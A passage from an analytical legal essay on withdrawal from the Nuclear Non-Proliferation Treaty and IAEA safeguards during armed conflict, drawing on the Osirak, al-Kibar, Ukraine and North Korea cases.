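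The requirement that events relate to the treaty's subject matter is more contentious. Evans regards nuclear threats, proliferation elsewhere and failure to disarm as plainly related, and thinks a state could reasonably interpret the requirement more broadly because the NPT is so closely tied to security in general. Bunn and Timerbaev take a narrower view and reject military exercises, one of North Korea's stated reasons for leaving, as grounds for withdrawal because the exercises involved no nuclear weapons and had nothing to do with non-proliferation.

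The notice period came from the test ban treaty, and no government is known to have objected to it. The period gives the Security Council time to consult, gather information and negotiate. The departing state remains a party until the three months end, so it cannot lawfully expel inspectors on the day it sends its notice.

### The American reading of the treaty in wartime

The United States also had an interpretation of how the NPT applied in wartime that did not depend on Article X. In the 1960s it kept nuclear weapons on the territory of NATO allies that had none of their own. American forces controlled the warheads, but allied forces might have used them in a major war. Article I of the NPT forbids nuclear-weapon states to transfer nuclear weapons, or control over them, to anyone. The allies therefore wanted to know what the draft treaty would still allow them to do.

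The United States answered in a document of four questions and answers dated 28 April 1967, which *The NPT and the Origins of NATO’s Nuclear…* (Alberque, 2017) reproduces in full. The third question was whether the treaty would prohibit the deployment of American nuclear weapons on allied soil. The answer was that the treaty does not deal with such arrangements, since they involve no transfer "unless and until a decision were made to go to war", at which point "the treaty would no longer be controlling". The purpose was to let the United States hand warheads to its allies in a major war without breaking Article I. The document does not mention inspections or attacks on non-nuclear states.

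The written answer covers any decision to go to war. Rusk narrowed it when he testified to the Senate in 1968. He said that in a general war involving the nuclear powers, treaties of this kind "would be terminated or suspended", which he called "almost an element of nature". But a limited local conflict that did not involve a nuclear-weapon state would not by itself release a party from its obligations, he said, though the party could invoke the withdrawal article.

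Rusk's testimony therefore gives limited help to a state that wants to stop performing its NPT duties because it has been bombed. If the attacker is not a nuclear-weapon state under the NPT and no nuclear power joins in, he would have expected the victim to rely on Article X. He did not clearly address a nuclear-weapon state that bombs a non-nuclear one with conventional weapons, as the United States did in Iran. Such an attack is not a local conflict in Rusk's sense, but it is also far from the general nuclear war he had in mind. Shaker quotes an analyst who inferred from the preamble's reference to the devastation of nuclear war that hostilities were not meant to suspend the treaty before any nuclear exchange.

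The interpretation's weight for other parties depends largely on what their silence meant. The American delegation gave Roshchin the document on the date it carries. According to Alberque, the Soviet side received it without comment and did not raise NATO's arrangements again in the negotiations. Rusk had told colleagues that Washington would be in "a strong position" if Moscow did not challenge the American public statement. American guidance from the previous month, in the National Security Archive's *Questions Most Likely to be Asked* (1967), assumed that the Soviets understood the interpretations but could not be expected to endorse existing NATO arrangements in public.

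This looks like an agreement to avoid a quarrel, so it is weaker evidence that Moscow accepted a rule about war. PIR Center's *Negotiations on Articles I II of the NPT* (2025) recounts that after the treaty entered into force, the Soviet Union muted its criticism of nuclear sharing but continued to hold that the practice violated at least the spirit of the NPT.

The case is weaker still for states outside the two alliances. Under Article 31 of the Vienna Convention, a document that some parties produce when they conclude a treaty forms part of its context only if the others accept it as related to the treaty. The United States showed its answers to key members of the Geneva committee, none of which objected, but it did not put them in the Senate record until 9 July 1968, eight days after the NPT opened for signature. The Washington Examiner opinion article *Can the NPT survive the US war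 on Iran?* (2026) treats Iran's failure to object as support for the American reading of the treaty as a whole, and adds that West Germany and Japan included that reading in their own declarations. But a state does not accept everything in another country's parliamentary record merely by joining the same treaty. Many parties have also objected openly. Nautilus Institute's *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty’s Gordian Knot* reports that they oppose all forms of nuclear sharing, including wartime use of the weapons by non-nuclear states' forces.

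The interpretation is therefore good evidence of what the United States and its allies understood, and they would find it awkward to disown, but it does not establish a wartime exception for every party. It also fits poorly with Article 3 of the ILC articles, under which war does not automatically end or suspend a treaty. Shaker suggests another legal basis, material breach, because handing over the warheads would itself violate Article I. But a material breach would give the injured parties a right to respond, which Washington did not want.

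### The state as sole judge

According to Evans, who agrees with them, most academic writers think Article X lets the withdrawing state judge whether its conditions are met. The text supports this reading, since it calls withdrawal a "right", makes it depend on whether the state "decides" that the events have occurred, and refers to the interests of "its" own country. The NPT also sets up no body to review the decision. Evans finds further support in the drafting history, because the negotiators deliberately left the terms vague and nobody objected to the state's role in applying them.

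Evans accepts only one legal limit, good faith, which is the general duty to perform treaties honestly. A state must believe what it writes in its withdrawal notice and may not use the events it cites as a pretext. Evans considers this a minor check, though a government that cites real and recent events has a better chance of persuading others. In *The Non-Proliferation Regime in Peril*, a commentary for JURIST, the law professor Ali Khan applies the deferential view to a state that has been bombed. He concludes that Iran would do no legal wrong by leaving the treaty after the attacks of June 2025, although he thinks its departure would cause more turmoil.

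### The case for outside review

Bunn and Timerbaev start from the Vienna Convention, which permits withdrawal in conformity with a treaty's own provisions or with the consent of all the parties. They argue that a state whose reasons do not meet the conditions in Article X has not withdrawn in conformity with the NPT. They rely most on two requirements added in 1965, that a withdrawing state give its reasons and notify the Security Council. The test ban treaty required neither, so they infer that the drafters must have wanted someone to read the statement and judge it. Bunn and Rhinelander (2005) make the same point in the subtitle of *The Right to Withdraw from the NPT*, "Article X is Not Unconditional". The US government took the opposite position at that year's NPT review conference, describing withdrawal as a sovereign right.

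Some of the historical evidence for review is weaker than it looks. Bunn and Timerbaev cite Egypt's remark about "absolute discretionary power" as a sign of general agreement with the American-Soviet draft. Nielsen and Simpson, who follow Shaker, present the remark as an argument for restricting the grounds. The final clause does not contain the restrictions Egypt described. The failed amendments may be better evidence, because Brazil and Nigeria would have had little reason to propose wider grounds if they had thought a state could already leave for any reason.

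Nielsen and Simpson take a position between the two camps. In their view, the state decides what counts as an extraordinary event, but it must have grounds and state them. The Security Council may then review and judge those grounds but may not veto the withdrawal. Bunn and Timerbaev go further and argue that the Council could delay or prevent a withdrawal that threatened the peace.

That last power, if the Council has it, comes from the UN Charter and does not depend on Article X. Under the Charter, the Council determines whether there is a threat to the peace, not whether a state had adequate reasons to leave the NPT. It could therefore act against a state with excellent reasons for leaving if the departure endangered its neighbours, while a permanent member's veto could block any response to a state with weak ones.

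The treaty's text alone favours the deferential view of who makes the decision, but that does not mean the conditions have no legal content. Other governments can say that a state acted in bad faith or cited events unrelated to the treaty, and they can refuse to recognise its withdrawal. However, the NPT has no procedure for turning their opinion into a binding ruling.

### Applying both views to a bombed reactor

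Suppose a non-nuclear-weapon state runs a research reactor under safeguards, and IAEA inspectors have found nothing wrong. A neighbour outside the NPT destroys the reactor with conventional bombs, says it acted to stop a weapons programme, and threatens to strike again if the state rebuilds. A month later, the attacked state gives notice of withdrawal from the NPT, citing the raid and the threat.

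On the view that the withdrawing state judges whether the conditions are met, this withdrawal is clearly valid. The government has named a real event that it plausibly believes has endangered the country, and nothing suggests a pretext, so it leaves the treaty when the three-month notice period ends.

A reviewer who applied the conditions strictly would probably reach the same result. Attacks on safeguarded reactors are rare enough to be extraordinary. They are also much more closely related to the NPT than a military exercise is, because the treaty required the safeguards on the reactor, protects the peaceful use of nuclear energy, and deals with the danger the attacker cited as its reason. At the 2026 NPT review conference, Iran and other states argued that unpunished attacks on nuclear facilities erode confidence in the whole system, according to The Astana Times' *Third Time is the Charm*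 (2026). The supreme interests condition is harder to meet because losing one research reactor may not jeopardize a country's security, so the withdrawal notice would rely heavily on the threat of further strikes.

The two views would lead to different answers if the facts changed. If the neighbour had bombed an oil terminal, the state might still call the attack a threat to its survival, and a deferential lawyer would find it hard to object. A stricter reviewer would answer that the attack had nothing to do with nuclear weapons. If the government waited five years, rebuilt the reactor and then cited the old raid, the stricter reviewer could ask whether the state's supreme interests were still in jeopardy. The deferential lawyer would treat the delay only as possible evidence of bad faith.

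Suppose that inspectors had caught the state hiding plutonium shortly before the raid, and that its leaders had already decided to build a bomb. Both views would condemn a withdrawal notice that used the attack as cover for that decision. But if the state decided to seek nuclear weapons only after the attack, its plan to acquire them after leaving would not by itself make the withdrawal dishonest. West Germany and Italy valued the withdrawal clause partly because the end of NATO might force them to reconsider their renunciation of nuclear weapons. If such a plan made a withdrawal dishonest, the clause would be of little use in the emergencies they had in mind.

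Even a state with a sound case for withdrawal would have to meet its safeguards obligations during the notice period. In that time, the Security Council could find a threat to the peace and order the state to keep its remaining material under safeguards after it left the treaty.

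## Iraq, Syria and Ukraine, attacked states that stayed in the NPT

The bombed reactor in that example closely resembles Iraq's Osirak research reactor near Baghdad. Israel, which has never joined the NPT, destroyed Osirak on 7 June 1981. Iraq stayed in the treaty, as did Syria after Israel bombed a building at al-Kibar in 2007, and Ukraine after Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022. None of the three appears to have claimed that war had suspended its safeguards agreement, although inspectors could not reach some sites in each country for a time.

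### Iraq puts off an inspection

Iraq's nuclear centre at Tuwaitha had two new French reactors, Tamuz-1 (better known as Osirak) and the much smaller Tamuz-2. IAEA inspectors checked the first French fuel when it arrived in late June 1980. War with Iran broke out in September, and an air attack that month slightly damaged Osirak. On 7 November, Iraq reportedly told the IAEA that its inspectors could not get to Baghdad at that time.

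The evidence for this notice is second-hand. Israel's ambassador, Yehuda Blum, quoted it from a memorandum by three French scientists in a speech recorded in the UN Security Council's *2288th Meeting* (1981). The memorandum also quoted a French source who called this a "completely new situation" that no treaty had foreseen.

The IAEA's account is consistent with Blum's. According to *The Annual Report for 1980* (1981), events late in 1980 drew attention to the problems of applying safeguards during armed conflict, but the Agency was able to arrange inspections "in the countries concerned". The report does not name the countries, which were presumably Iran and Iraq.

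The inspection took place on 18 and 19 January 1981, about ten weeks after the reported notice. *Safeguards and Tamuz*, by Gruemm, the head of the Agency's safeguards department, describes a visit at night under war conditions. Iraq had restricted access to the site and imposed a blackout, so the inspectors could use only strong flashlights in rooms with large uncovered windows. They identified and accounted for all the fuel, which lay under water in a channel, and for the stored natural and depleted uranium.

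Iraq's notice, as Blum quoted it, was about travel to Baghdad at a particular time. It did not deny the duty to admit inspectors, so the notice fits excused non-performance better than suspension. The night visit was also an altered inspection of the kind the model agreement calls for.

The delay did little harm because Iraq had little fuel. The French shipment contained about 12 kg of highly enriched uranium, roughly half of the 25 kg that the Agency treats as enough for a nuclear explosive. The Agency had therefore planned only two or three inspections a year, and less than seven months passed between its visits in June 1980 and January 1981. Israel disputed this reasoning, citing the French scientists' conclusion that Iraq already had enough material for two bombs.

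A similar delay a year or two later could have been much more serious. Gruemm writes that the Agency expected to inspect every two weeks once Iraq had more than 25 kg of fresh or nearly fresh highly enriched uranium. On that schedule, a ten-week delay would have meant about five missed inspections.

The Agency's Director General, Sigvard Eklund, told the Security Council in June 1981 that safeguards in Iraq had been "satisfactorily applied to date", including during the war with Iran. His statement describes the result fairly, because the January inspection found nothing missing, but it omits the November notice and the delay. Blum used the same episode to argue that a state could block inspections for a while "without causing any reaction". There is no sign that the Agency objected formally, so the case does not show how the Agency would have answered a claim that war had suspended the agreement.

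### Inspections after the bombing of Osirak

Eklund told the Council that all the facilities and fuel at Tuwaitha, in Iraq, were under NPT safeguards when Israel bombed the site. His account contradicts Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, who said in September 2025 that safeguarded nuclear facilities had come under military attack for the first time in history, according to Iran International's *Iran cites wartime-like conditions, ties IAEA inspections to new safeguards* (2025).

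The Agency had planned an inspection for the end of June but brought it forward because of the attack. Its inspectors were at Tuwaitha on 18 June, eleven days after the raid. They could not enter the wrecked reactor building, and suspected unexploded bombs kept them away from a damaged store. Iraq suggested that they inspect the store anyway if they signed a waiver releasing Iraq from responsibility, but the inspectors could not sign one.

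Iraq offered the inspectors access at their own risk, and they did not take it up. Neither side treated the safeguards agreement as suspended. The obstacle was physical and applied only to particular buildings.

On 9 November Iraq told the Agency that it had removed the unexploded bombs and some damaged radioactive sources, and that the building was safe to approach. Two inspectors, one French and one Soviet, arrived six days later. They found all 39 French fuel assemblies, one in a rack in the reactor hall and 38 in the pool of Tamuz-2, which the bombs had missed. The total matched the earlier counts. The Agency finished accounting for the French fuel just over five months after the attack.

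That outcome depended on luck as well as cooperation. The fuel came in solid, countable assemblies, and most of it was in an undamaged building.

### Why Iraq stayed in the treaty

Iraq had a good case for withdrawal under Article X. Israel, a state outside the treaty, had destroyed Iraq's largest reactor, and its prime minister, Menachem Begin, had said that Israel would do all it could to destroy the reactor again if Iraq rebuilt it. Iraq's foreign minister, Saadoun Hammadi, cited that threat when he addressed the UN Security Council on 12 June, but did not mention leaving the treaty (*2280th Meeting*, 1981).

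Hammadi instead based his case on Iraq's membership in the NPT, and a withdrawal notice would have undercut it. He pointed out that Iraq had signed the treaty on the day it opened for signature, despite what he called its "basic imbalances and discrimination", and had accepted safeguards on all its nuclear activities. He quoted Article IV on the right to peaceful nuclear energy and contrasted Iraq's record with Israel's refusal to join. He asked the Council to impose mandatory sanctions on Israel and to demand that it open its nuclear installations to inspection.

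The approach won Iraq wide support. More than fifty speakers joined the debate, and several repeated the point that Iraq was a treaty member under inspection while Israel, its attacker, was outside the treaty. The United States, Israel's closest ally, voted for the resolution, and its ambassador, Jeane Kirkpatrick, praised Hammadi's restraint.

Iraq also had a practical reason to stay, although Hammadi did not mention it. Its reactors and fuel came from abroad, and Article III of the NPT forbids members to supply such items to non-nuclear-weapon states without safeguards. If Iraq had left the treaty, France could hardly have helped it rebuild without a new safeguards agreement. Withdrawal would also have seemed to confirm Israeli fears. The Israeli physicist Yuval Ne'eman had argued that safeguards were good as long as states respected them, but that a country could leave the treaty on three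 months' notice.

Blum, speaking for Israel, told the UN Security Council that the NPT "envisages conditions of peace", which did not exist in the Middle East, and that it was therefore no effective guarantee against the spread of nuclear weapons there. He was explaining why Israel had not joined, and did not claim that war released existing members. Iraq, which was at war with Iran and had never made peace with Israel, could have made a similar argument about its own obligations but did not.

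Iraq stayed in the NPT but did not comply with it. The Independent's *Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq nuclear reactor* (2021) reports that the attack and the war with Iran ended Iraq's cooperation with European nuclear firms and led it to pursue its nuclear programme in secret. The US State Department's intelligence branch predicted at the time that Iraq would spend years trying to evade inspectors. Iraq's continued membership is therefore good evidence of its stated position on its legal duties, but not of an intention to fulfil them. Membership may even have helped to hide the work, since a withdrawal notice would have attracted attention.

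The bombing of Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War again tested its accounts of nuclear material. At the height of the air campaign, Iraq moved irradiated highly enriched uranium out of Tuwaitha and buried it in pits on farmland. According to the IAEA Bulletin (1992), the Iraqis readily showed inspectors the pits and helped them verify the material. By then, however, the Security Council had ordered Iraq to accept inspections as a condition of the ceasefire, so this cooperation is weak evidence of how Iraq would have acted under the safeguards agreement alone. Inspectors then uncovered Iraq's undeclared programme, and in July 1991 the IAEA Board found Iraq in non-compliance.

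### Resolution 487

The UN Security Council unanimously adopted *Resolution 487 (1981)* on 19 June 1981. The resolution condemned the Israeli attack as a violation of the UN Charter and called on Israel to refrain from any such acts or threats in future. Its preamble recalls that Iraq had belonged to the NPT since 1970 and had accepted safeguards on all its nuclear activities, and that the Agency had found that the safeguards were working.

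The operative paragraphs, which the United Nations also publishes, contain four points that matter for an attacked state:

- The attack was "a serious threat to the entire IAEA safeguards regime".
- Iraq and all other states have an "inalienable sovereign right" to develop nuclear programmes for peaceful purposes.
- Israel should urgently place its own nuclear facilities under IAEA safeguards.
- Iraq was entitled to "appropriate redress" for the destruction.

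The resolution thus gave Iraq a claim against its attacker but did not release it from inspections. It does not mention suspension or Article X, but no government had raised either, so the omission is weak evidence that the Council rejected them. The preamble is more useful, because it treats Iraq's acceptance of safeguards as continuing and as a reason for supporting Iraq. A state that expelled inspectors in response to an attack would find it harder to rely on the same reasoning.

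The resolution also shows how little an attacked state may receive for its compliance, since it contains no sanctions. Kirkpatrick had said that Washington would approve no decision that harmed Israel's basic interests, and Uganda's delegate said he would have preferred mandatory measures but supported the draft because Iraq accepted it. Later that year, the UN General Assembly's *Resolution 36/27* noted "with concern" that Israel refused to comply.

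The IAEA's General Conference, made up of all its member states, went somewhat further in September 1981. It called the raid an attack on the Agency and its safeguards, and suspended assistance to Israel. Iraq continued to press its grievance at the conference. IAEA records of the 1985 meeting include the complaint that Iraq had waited several years for Israel to comply with the resolutions and withdraw its threat to strike again.

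### Syria and the duty to account for a destroyed site

On 6 September 2007 Israel bombed a building at al-Kibar, in Syria's Deir ez-Zor province. Unlike Osirak, the site was unknown to the IAEA. Only in April 2008 did the United States tell the Agency that the building might have been a nearly finished reactor. By then Syria had cleared the ruins and put up a new building.

Syria allowed inspectors to visit al-Kibar once, in June 2008. Their samples contained particles of processed natural uranium that did not match anything Syria had declared, and Syria suggested that the particles came from Israeli missiles. It then refused further visits to al-Kibar and access to three other sites that the Agency thought might be connected to it. Syria argued that these were military sites with no nuclear role, so the safeguards agreement gave inspectors no right to enter them. It did not justify its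 refusal by claiming that the air strike, or its long-standing state of war with Israel, had suspended the agreement.

The Agency continued to pursue the case after the building was destroyed. In May 2011 its Director General, Yukiya Amano, reported that the building was very likely a reactor that Syria should have declared. On 9 June the Board found Syria in non-compliance, by 17 votes to 6 with 11 abstentions, and reported the finding to the Security Council, which took no action.

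The finding concerned Syria's failure to declare the reactor and provide its design. Syria had committed that breach before the strike, so the finding does not establish what a state must do about a declared plant that an enemy destroys. But the Agency continued to ask for access and documents after the strike, on the basis that Syria still had to show that its declarations were complete. If the destruction of a site ended that duty, a state could escape an investigation because an attacker had destroyed the evidence.

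In 2013, during the Syrian civil war, the Agency itself postponed its yearly check of the nuclear material at a small declared research reactor near Damascus, citing the security situation and the small amount of material there. Syria was still obliged to accept the delayed check, as Iraq had been in 1980.

Syria never gave notice of withdrawal and does not appear to have seriously threatened it. The government that replaced Bashar al-Assad in December 2024 agreed in June 2025 to give inspectors immediate access to the suspected sites. By September 2025 the Agency had reported finding uranium particles in samples it took in 2024 at one of the three related locations. The new authorities said they had no information that could explain the particles. Eighteen years after the strike, the Agency was still pursuing the question with a government that had no part in building the site.

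### Ukraine reports and admits inspectors during an invasion

Ukraine's safeguards agreement has been in force since 1998. An additional protocol, which gives the IAEA more information and wider access, has supplemented it since 2006. When Russian troops occupied the area around the closed Chornobyl power plant in February 2022, Ukraine continued to apply its safeguards agreement, sending the IAEA a special report stating that it had lost control of the nuclear material there.

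The war temporarily prevented some of the Agency's work. In March 2022 the Agency stopped receiving data in Vienna from its monitoring equipment at Chornobyl, and data from the Zaporizhzhia plant, which Russian forces had seized, was also interrupted. Inspectors returned to Chornobyl in late April, after the Russian withdrawal, and worked to restore the monitoring there. They did not reach Zaporizhzhia until September. Inspections continued at Ukraine's other nuclear power plants.

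The Agency's regular reports on Ukraine cover safeguards separately from nuclear safety. They describe inspections under Ukraine's safeguards agreement and additional protocol, and record lost data or blocked access as gaps at particular sites. The reports from 2022 to 2025 repeatedly stated that the Agency had found no indication of a proliferation concern. The Zaporizhzhia plant remained under Ukraine's safeguards agreement throughout, despite Russia's claim to it.

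Ukraine also had a direct interest in inspections. In October 2022 Russia accused it of preparing a "dirty bomb", a conventional explosive that spreads radioactive material. Ukraine invited the Agency to inspect three places Russia had named, and the inspectors found no sign of undeclared nuclear activities. Ukraine could not have answered the accusation so quickly if it had suspended safeguards.

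Ukraine is the strongest of the three examples against a general wartime right to suspend safeguards. The war has been longer and larger than the strikes on Iraq or Syria, and Ukraine was willing to suspend another arms treaty, the landmine ban, in 2025. But keeping safeguards in place is easier for Ukraine than for a state whose enrichment plants have been destroyed. Most of Ukraine's nuclear material is in power plants that inspectors can still enter, and Ukraine has no reason to fear that their findings will help its enemy choose targets.

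Ukraine established a legal basis for withdrawal before it joined the NPT. In the November 1994 law approving accession, its parliament declared that the use of force against Ukraine by a nuclear-weapon state would amount to exceptional circumstances jeopardizing its supreme interests. This wording closely follows Article X, and Russia's invasion plainly fits it. If asked how a conventional invasion relates to the treaty's subject matter, Ukraine could reply that it gave up the Soviet warheads on its territory in return for security assurances from Russia, the United States and the United Kingdom.

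Several politicians have proposed or hinted at using that option. In 2014, after Russia seized Crimea, members of parliament introduced a bill to leave the NPT, but it never became law. Days before the 2022 invasion, President Volodymyr Zelensky said that if the assurances failed, Ukraine would have every right to doubt the whole package of decisions made in 1994. In October 2024 he said he had told Donald Trump that Ukraine would need either nuclear weapons or NATO membership. He said the same day that Ukraine was choosing NATO and was not building nuclear weapons, and the foreign ministry reaffirmed Ukraine's commitment to the NPT.

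## North Korea's two withdrawal announcements, 1993 and 2003

North Korea is the only state that has announced its withdrawal from the NPT. It did so in March 1993 and again in January 2003, each time citing American threats and pressure from the IAEA. Unlike Iraq, Syria and Ukraine, it had not been attacked, so its case is a poor guide to whether bombing justifies withdrawal. But it is the only practical test so far of the notice period in Article X and of how other governments respond when a state invokes the article.

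### The demand for special inspections

North Korea joined the NPT in December 1985, but its safeguards agreement entered into force only in April 1992. A month later, in its first report to the IAEA, it declared some plutonium that it said it had separated from spent reactor fuel in a single operation in 1990. Inspectors took samples at the separation plant, the Radiochemical Laboratory in the Yongbyon nuclear centre. By July the results no longer fitted the declaration, because the plutonium matched neither the declared history of the fuel nor the waste. According to the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993), North Korea might have had "grams or kilograms" of undeclared plutonium.

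*Letter dated 21 March 1995 from the Permanent Representative* (Pak, 1995) forwarded a North Korean government memorandum on the dispute. The memorandum blamed the Agency's calculations, arguing that inspectors had used an average figure for the fuel when the damaged rods needed a separate calculation. It also said that scientists had poured solution from a 1975 experiment into the waste tank.

Samples from old waste could have helped settle the question, so the Agency asked to visit two sites at Yongbyon where it believed North Korea kept such waste. Its officials had briefly seen one of them in September 1992, a military-controlled building that appeared to have one storey, but later information indicated that it also had a level below ground. North Korea refused further access because it considered the sites military and because the Agency had relied on another country's intelligence.

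On 9 February 1993 the Agency's Director General, Hans Blix, formally requested a special inspection. On 25 February the Board of Governors declared the requested access essential and urgent, so North Korea had to grant it without waiting for arbitration.

### "Semi-war" and the notice of 12 March 1993

Blix had asked North Korea to receive an inspection team on 16 March. On 10 March the minister for atomic energy, Choi Hak Gun, replied that the United States and South Korea had resumed Team Spirit, a large joint military exercise, and that North Korea had been in a "state of the semi-war" since the previous day. He wrote that his government therefore had to reserve its decision on the team. Blix answered the same day that this "cannot impede the implementation of the safeguards agreement".

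Iraq's delay in 1980 had drawn no such reply, but Iraq was fighting a war and an air attack had damaged its reactor. Nothing physically prevented inspectors from reaching Yongbyon, and North Korea had already refused access to the two sites before the exercise resumed. Blix's answer is therefore good evidence that the Agency does not let a state stop inspections by declaring an emergency, but weaker evidence of what the Agency thinks a state must do when inspectors would be in real danger.

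Two days later North Korea announced its withdrawal from the NPT "as a measure to defend its supreme interests". Its statement, which the IAEA reproduced in full, gave two main reasons:

- **Team Spirit**, which North Korea described as a rehearsal for nuclear war. It also accused the United States of still keeping nuclear weapons in South Korea.
- **The Board's resolution of 25 February**, which it saw as an attempt to open its military bases to the United States, "a belligerent party", through the Agency.

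The Korean War ended in 1953 with an armistice but no peace treaty, hence the reference to a belligerent party. North Korea might have argued that the unfinished war had suspended its NPT obligations. It used the exit clause instead, which implies that it regarded the treaty as still in force.

Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, the three depositary states that keep the NPT's official records, questioned whether these reasons amounted to extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject matter. They also pointed out that they had given North Korea, as a non-nuclear member of the treaty, assurances about nuclear weapons. *Letter dated 2 April 1993 addressed to the Secretary-General* (Batsanov, Weston and Ledogar, 1993) circulated their joint statement of 1 April.

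Bunn and Timerbaev's doubts are easier to justify for the Board's resolution than for the Team Spirit exercise. The safeguards agreement provides for special inspections, so requesting one is part of the treaty system's ordinary operation, even if the state thinks the request is mistaken. A real nuclear threat, however, would clearly relate to the treaty's subject. North Korea's case on Team Spirit, which Bunn and Timerbaev reject, depended on treating the exercise as preparation for using nuclear weapons.

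The joint statement supports the view that other parties may examine a withdrawing state's reasons. But the three governments urged North Korea to retract its notice instead of declaring it invalid, which suggests they thought it had some effect.

The Agency continued to insist on inspections. Blix told North Korea on 12 March that its safeguards agreement remained in force throughout the three months' notice. Choi replied that his country could not receive the inspectors. Blix then offered to discuss arrangements that would ease North Korea's security concerns, as long as they did not make the inspection less effective. On 30 March Choi denied that North Korea was rejecting the agreement as a whole but said that special inspections were not open to discussion. On 1 April the Board found North Korea in non-compliance and reported it to the Security Council. The finding covered North Korea's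 refusal to allow ordinary ad hoc inspections as well as access to the two sites.

On 11 May the Council adopted Resolution 825 by 13 votes to none, with China and Pakistan abstaining. The resolution called on North Korea to reconsider its announcement and comply with its safeguards agreement, and noted the depositaries' doubts about North Korea's reasons for withdrawing. It imposed no sanctions and did not rule on whether the notice was valid.

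### The suspension of 11 June 1993

North Korean and American diplomats met in New York in June, as the notice period was running out. Quinones (2008), the American note-taker, recalls in *VOA Note #13* that Washington wanted North Korea to agree to remain in the treaty. After hours of argument, the North Korean diplomat Li Yong-ho suggested that his country "suspend" its withdrawal instead. The Americans accepted this in exchange for North Korea's promise to maintain full-scope safeguards, meaning inspections of all its nuclear material.

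They got somewhat less in the published text. The DPRK and United States Governments' *Joint Statement* of 11 June includes full-scope safeguards only in a list of agreed principles. North Korea "decided unilaterally to suspend as long as it considers necessary" the entry into effect of its withdrawal. The statement contains no revocation of North Korea's notice, and it leaves the length of the suspension to North Korea alone.

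Quinones gives the deadline as 11 June, but three months from 12 March ended on 12 June. North Korea's later claim that it had one day of notice left depends on the 12 June date.

After the press conference, North Korea's chief negotiator, Kang Sok-ju, told his American counterpart, Robert Gallucci, that the talks could not continue if Washington kept using the term "special inspection". Gallucci agreed to leave it out of future statements. The IAEA's demand for special inspections, which had led to the crisis, therefore remained unresolved, and the agreement the two governments reached the following year replaced it with vaguer language about meeting the IAEA's needs.

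### A "unique status" under the treaty

North Korea concluded from the suspension that it was neither fully bound by the NPT nor outside it. A government statement sent to the Security Council called this a "special status" in which it had no obligation to accept routine and ad hoc inspections (Pak, 1994, *Letter dated 25 March 1994 from the Permanent Representative*). North Korea would allow only visits that preserved the "continuity of safeguards", such as those to service the Agency's cameras.

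North Korea used this status to decide for itself what inspectors could do. In early 1994 it refused to let them take swabs around the glove boxes at the Radiochemical Laboratory, which could have revealed recent work with plutonium. It offered liquid from nearby tanks instead. The Agency said that without the swabs it could not verify that no reprocessing had taken place. That spring North Korea unloaded the fuel from its reactor over the Agency's objections, citing the same status.

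The IAEA never accepted North Korea's claim to this status. Mohamed ElBaradei, its Director General in 2003, called the status "legally untenable" in his *Introductory Statement to the Board of Governors* and recalled that both the Board and the General Conference had declared the safeguards agreement binding and in force.

The text of the safeguards agreement supports the Agency's position. Article 26 keeps the agreement in force for as long as North Korea is party to the NPT, and a state whose withdrawal has not taken effect is still a party. If North Korea owed full safeguards during the notice period, it could not owe less after suspending its withdrawal. In a January 1995 memorandum, it conceded that it was "obligated to accept inspections" under the agreement, though it argued that this obligation did not extend to military sites.

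North Korea also argued in that memorandum that the United States and the Agency's secretariat had both agreed to the limited inspections. This is its stronger argument, because the Agency did negotiate the terms of particular visits. But the Agency did not give up its right to further access by accepting limited access, and the Board kept adopting resolutions demanding full compliance.

In June 1994 North Korea also gave up its membership of the IAEA. *North Korea's Withdrawal from the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty* (Kirgis, 2003) explains that leaving the IAEA ended neither the country's NPT membership nor its safeguards agreement, which depends on the NPT rather than on IAEA membership.

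The Agreed Framework, which North Korea and the United States signed in October 1994, eased the dispute for eight years. North Korea agreed to freeze its plutonium programme under IAEA monitoring, to remain a party to the NPT and eventually to comply fully with its safeguards agreement. In return, the United States promised fuel oil, two power reactors of a type less suited to making weapons material, and formal assurances against nuclear attack.

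### The announcement of 10 January 2003

The Agreed Framework broke down in late 2002. In October the United States announced that North Korea had admitted to a secret uranium enrichment programme. North Korea later denied making the admission. Deliveries of fuel oil then stopped. Between 22 and 24 December, North Korea cut the Agency's seals and disrupted its surveillance equipment at Yongbyon, as the Arms Control Association's *North Korea Quits NPT, Says It Will Restart Nuclear Facilities* recounts. It ordered the inspectors out on 27 December, and they left on 31 December.

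North Korea took these steps before giving any new notice of withdrawal, so they breached the safeguards agreement however the notice period is counted. On 6 January 2003 the Board called on North Korea to comply and described it as a party to the NPT.

Four days later North Korea announced its withdrawal again. The DPRK Government's *Official Statement of the Government of The DPR of Korea* (2003) objected to the Agency's resolution of 6 January and to ElBaradei's warning that he would take the matter to the Security Council within weeks. Its complaints against the United States included President George W. Bush's description of North Korea as part of an "axis of evil", the end of the oil deliveries, and threats of blockade and "military punishment". It also said that Washington had singled out North Korea as a target for a pre-emptive nuclear attack.

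The alleged nuclear threat is more closely connected to the NPT than a military exercise is, and the United States had promised in 1994 to give assurances against it. But North Korea was again describing something that might happen, so it had to argue that the threat itself had already jeopardized its supreme interests. Kirgis, who takes the deferential view of Article X, considers it irrelevant whether the allegations were true.

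There is still reason to doubt North Korea's good faith. In its January statement, North Korea denied any intention to produce nuclear weapons and promised that "at this stage" its nuclear activities would serve only peaceful purposes. On 6 April, after the invasion of Iraq, its foreign ministry said that only a "tremendous military deterrent force" could prevent war and that disarming through inspections invited an attack. North Korea tested a nuclear device in October 2006. It may have changed its position because of what it learned from the invasion of Iraq, but it had expelled the inspectors months earlier.

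### One day of notice or three months

In 2003, North Korea said that its withdrawal would take effect "automatically and immediately". Its foreign minister, Paek Nam-sun, told the Security Council that the effective date was 11 January, according to the Sunday Observer's *North Korea shrugs off backlash over nuclear pact withdrawal* (2003). The claim that withdrawal could be immediate depended on what had happened to North Korea's 1993 withdrawal notice.

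| Treatment of the 1993 notice | Calculation | Exit from the NPT |
|---|---|---|
| Paused on 11 June 1993 | 91 of the 92 days had passed, and the last one ran from 10 January 2003 | 11 January 2003 |
| Revoked or lapsed | A new period of three months ran from 10 January 2003 | 10 April 2003 |

The NPT has no provision for pausing a notice of withdrawal. The nearest general rule is Article 68 of the Vienna Convention, under which a state may revoke a notice "at any time before it takes effect". The Convention does not apply directly to the NPT, which is older, but lawyers can use it as a guide to customary law. Article 68 covers only revocation, but North Korea could argue that the power to cancel a notice must include the lesser power to suspend it.

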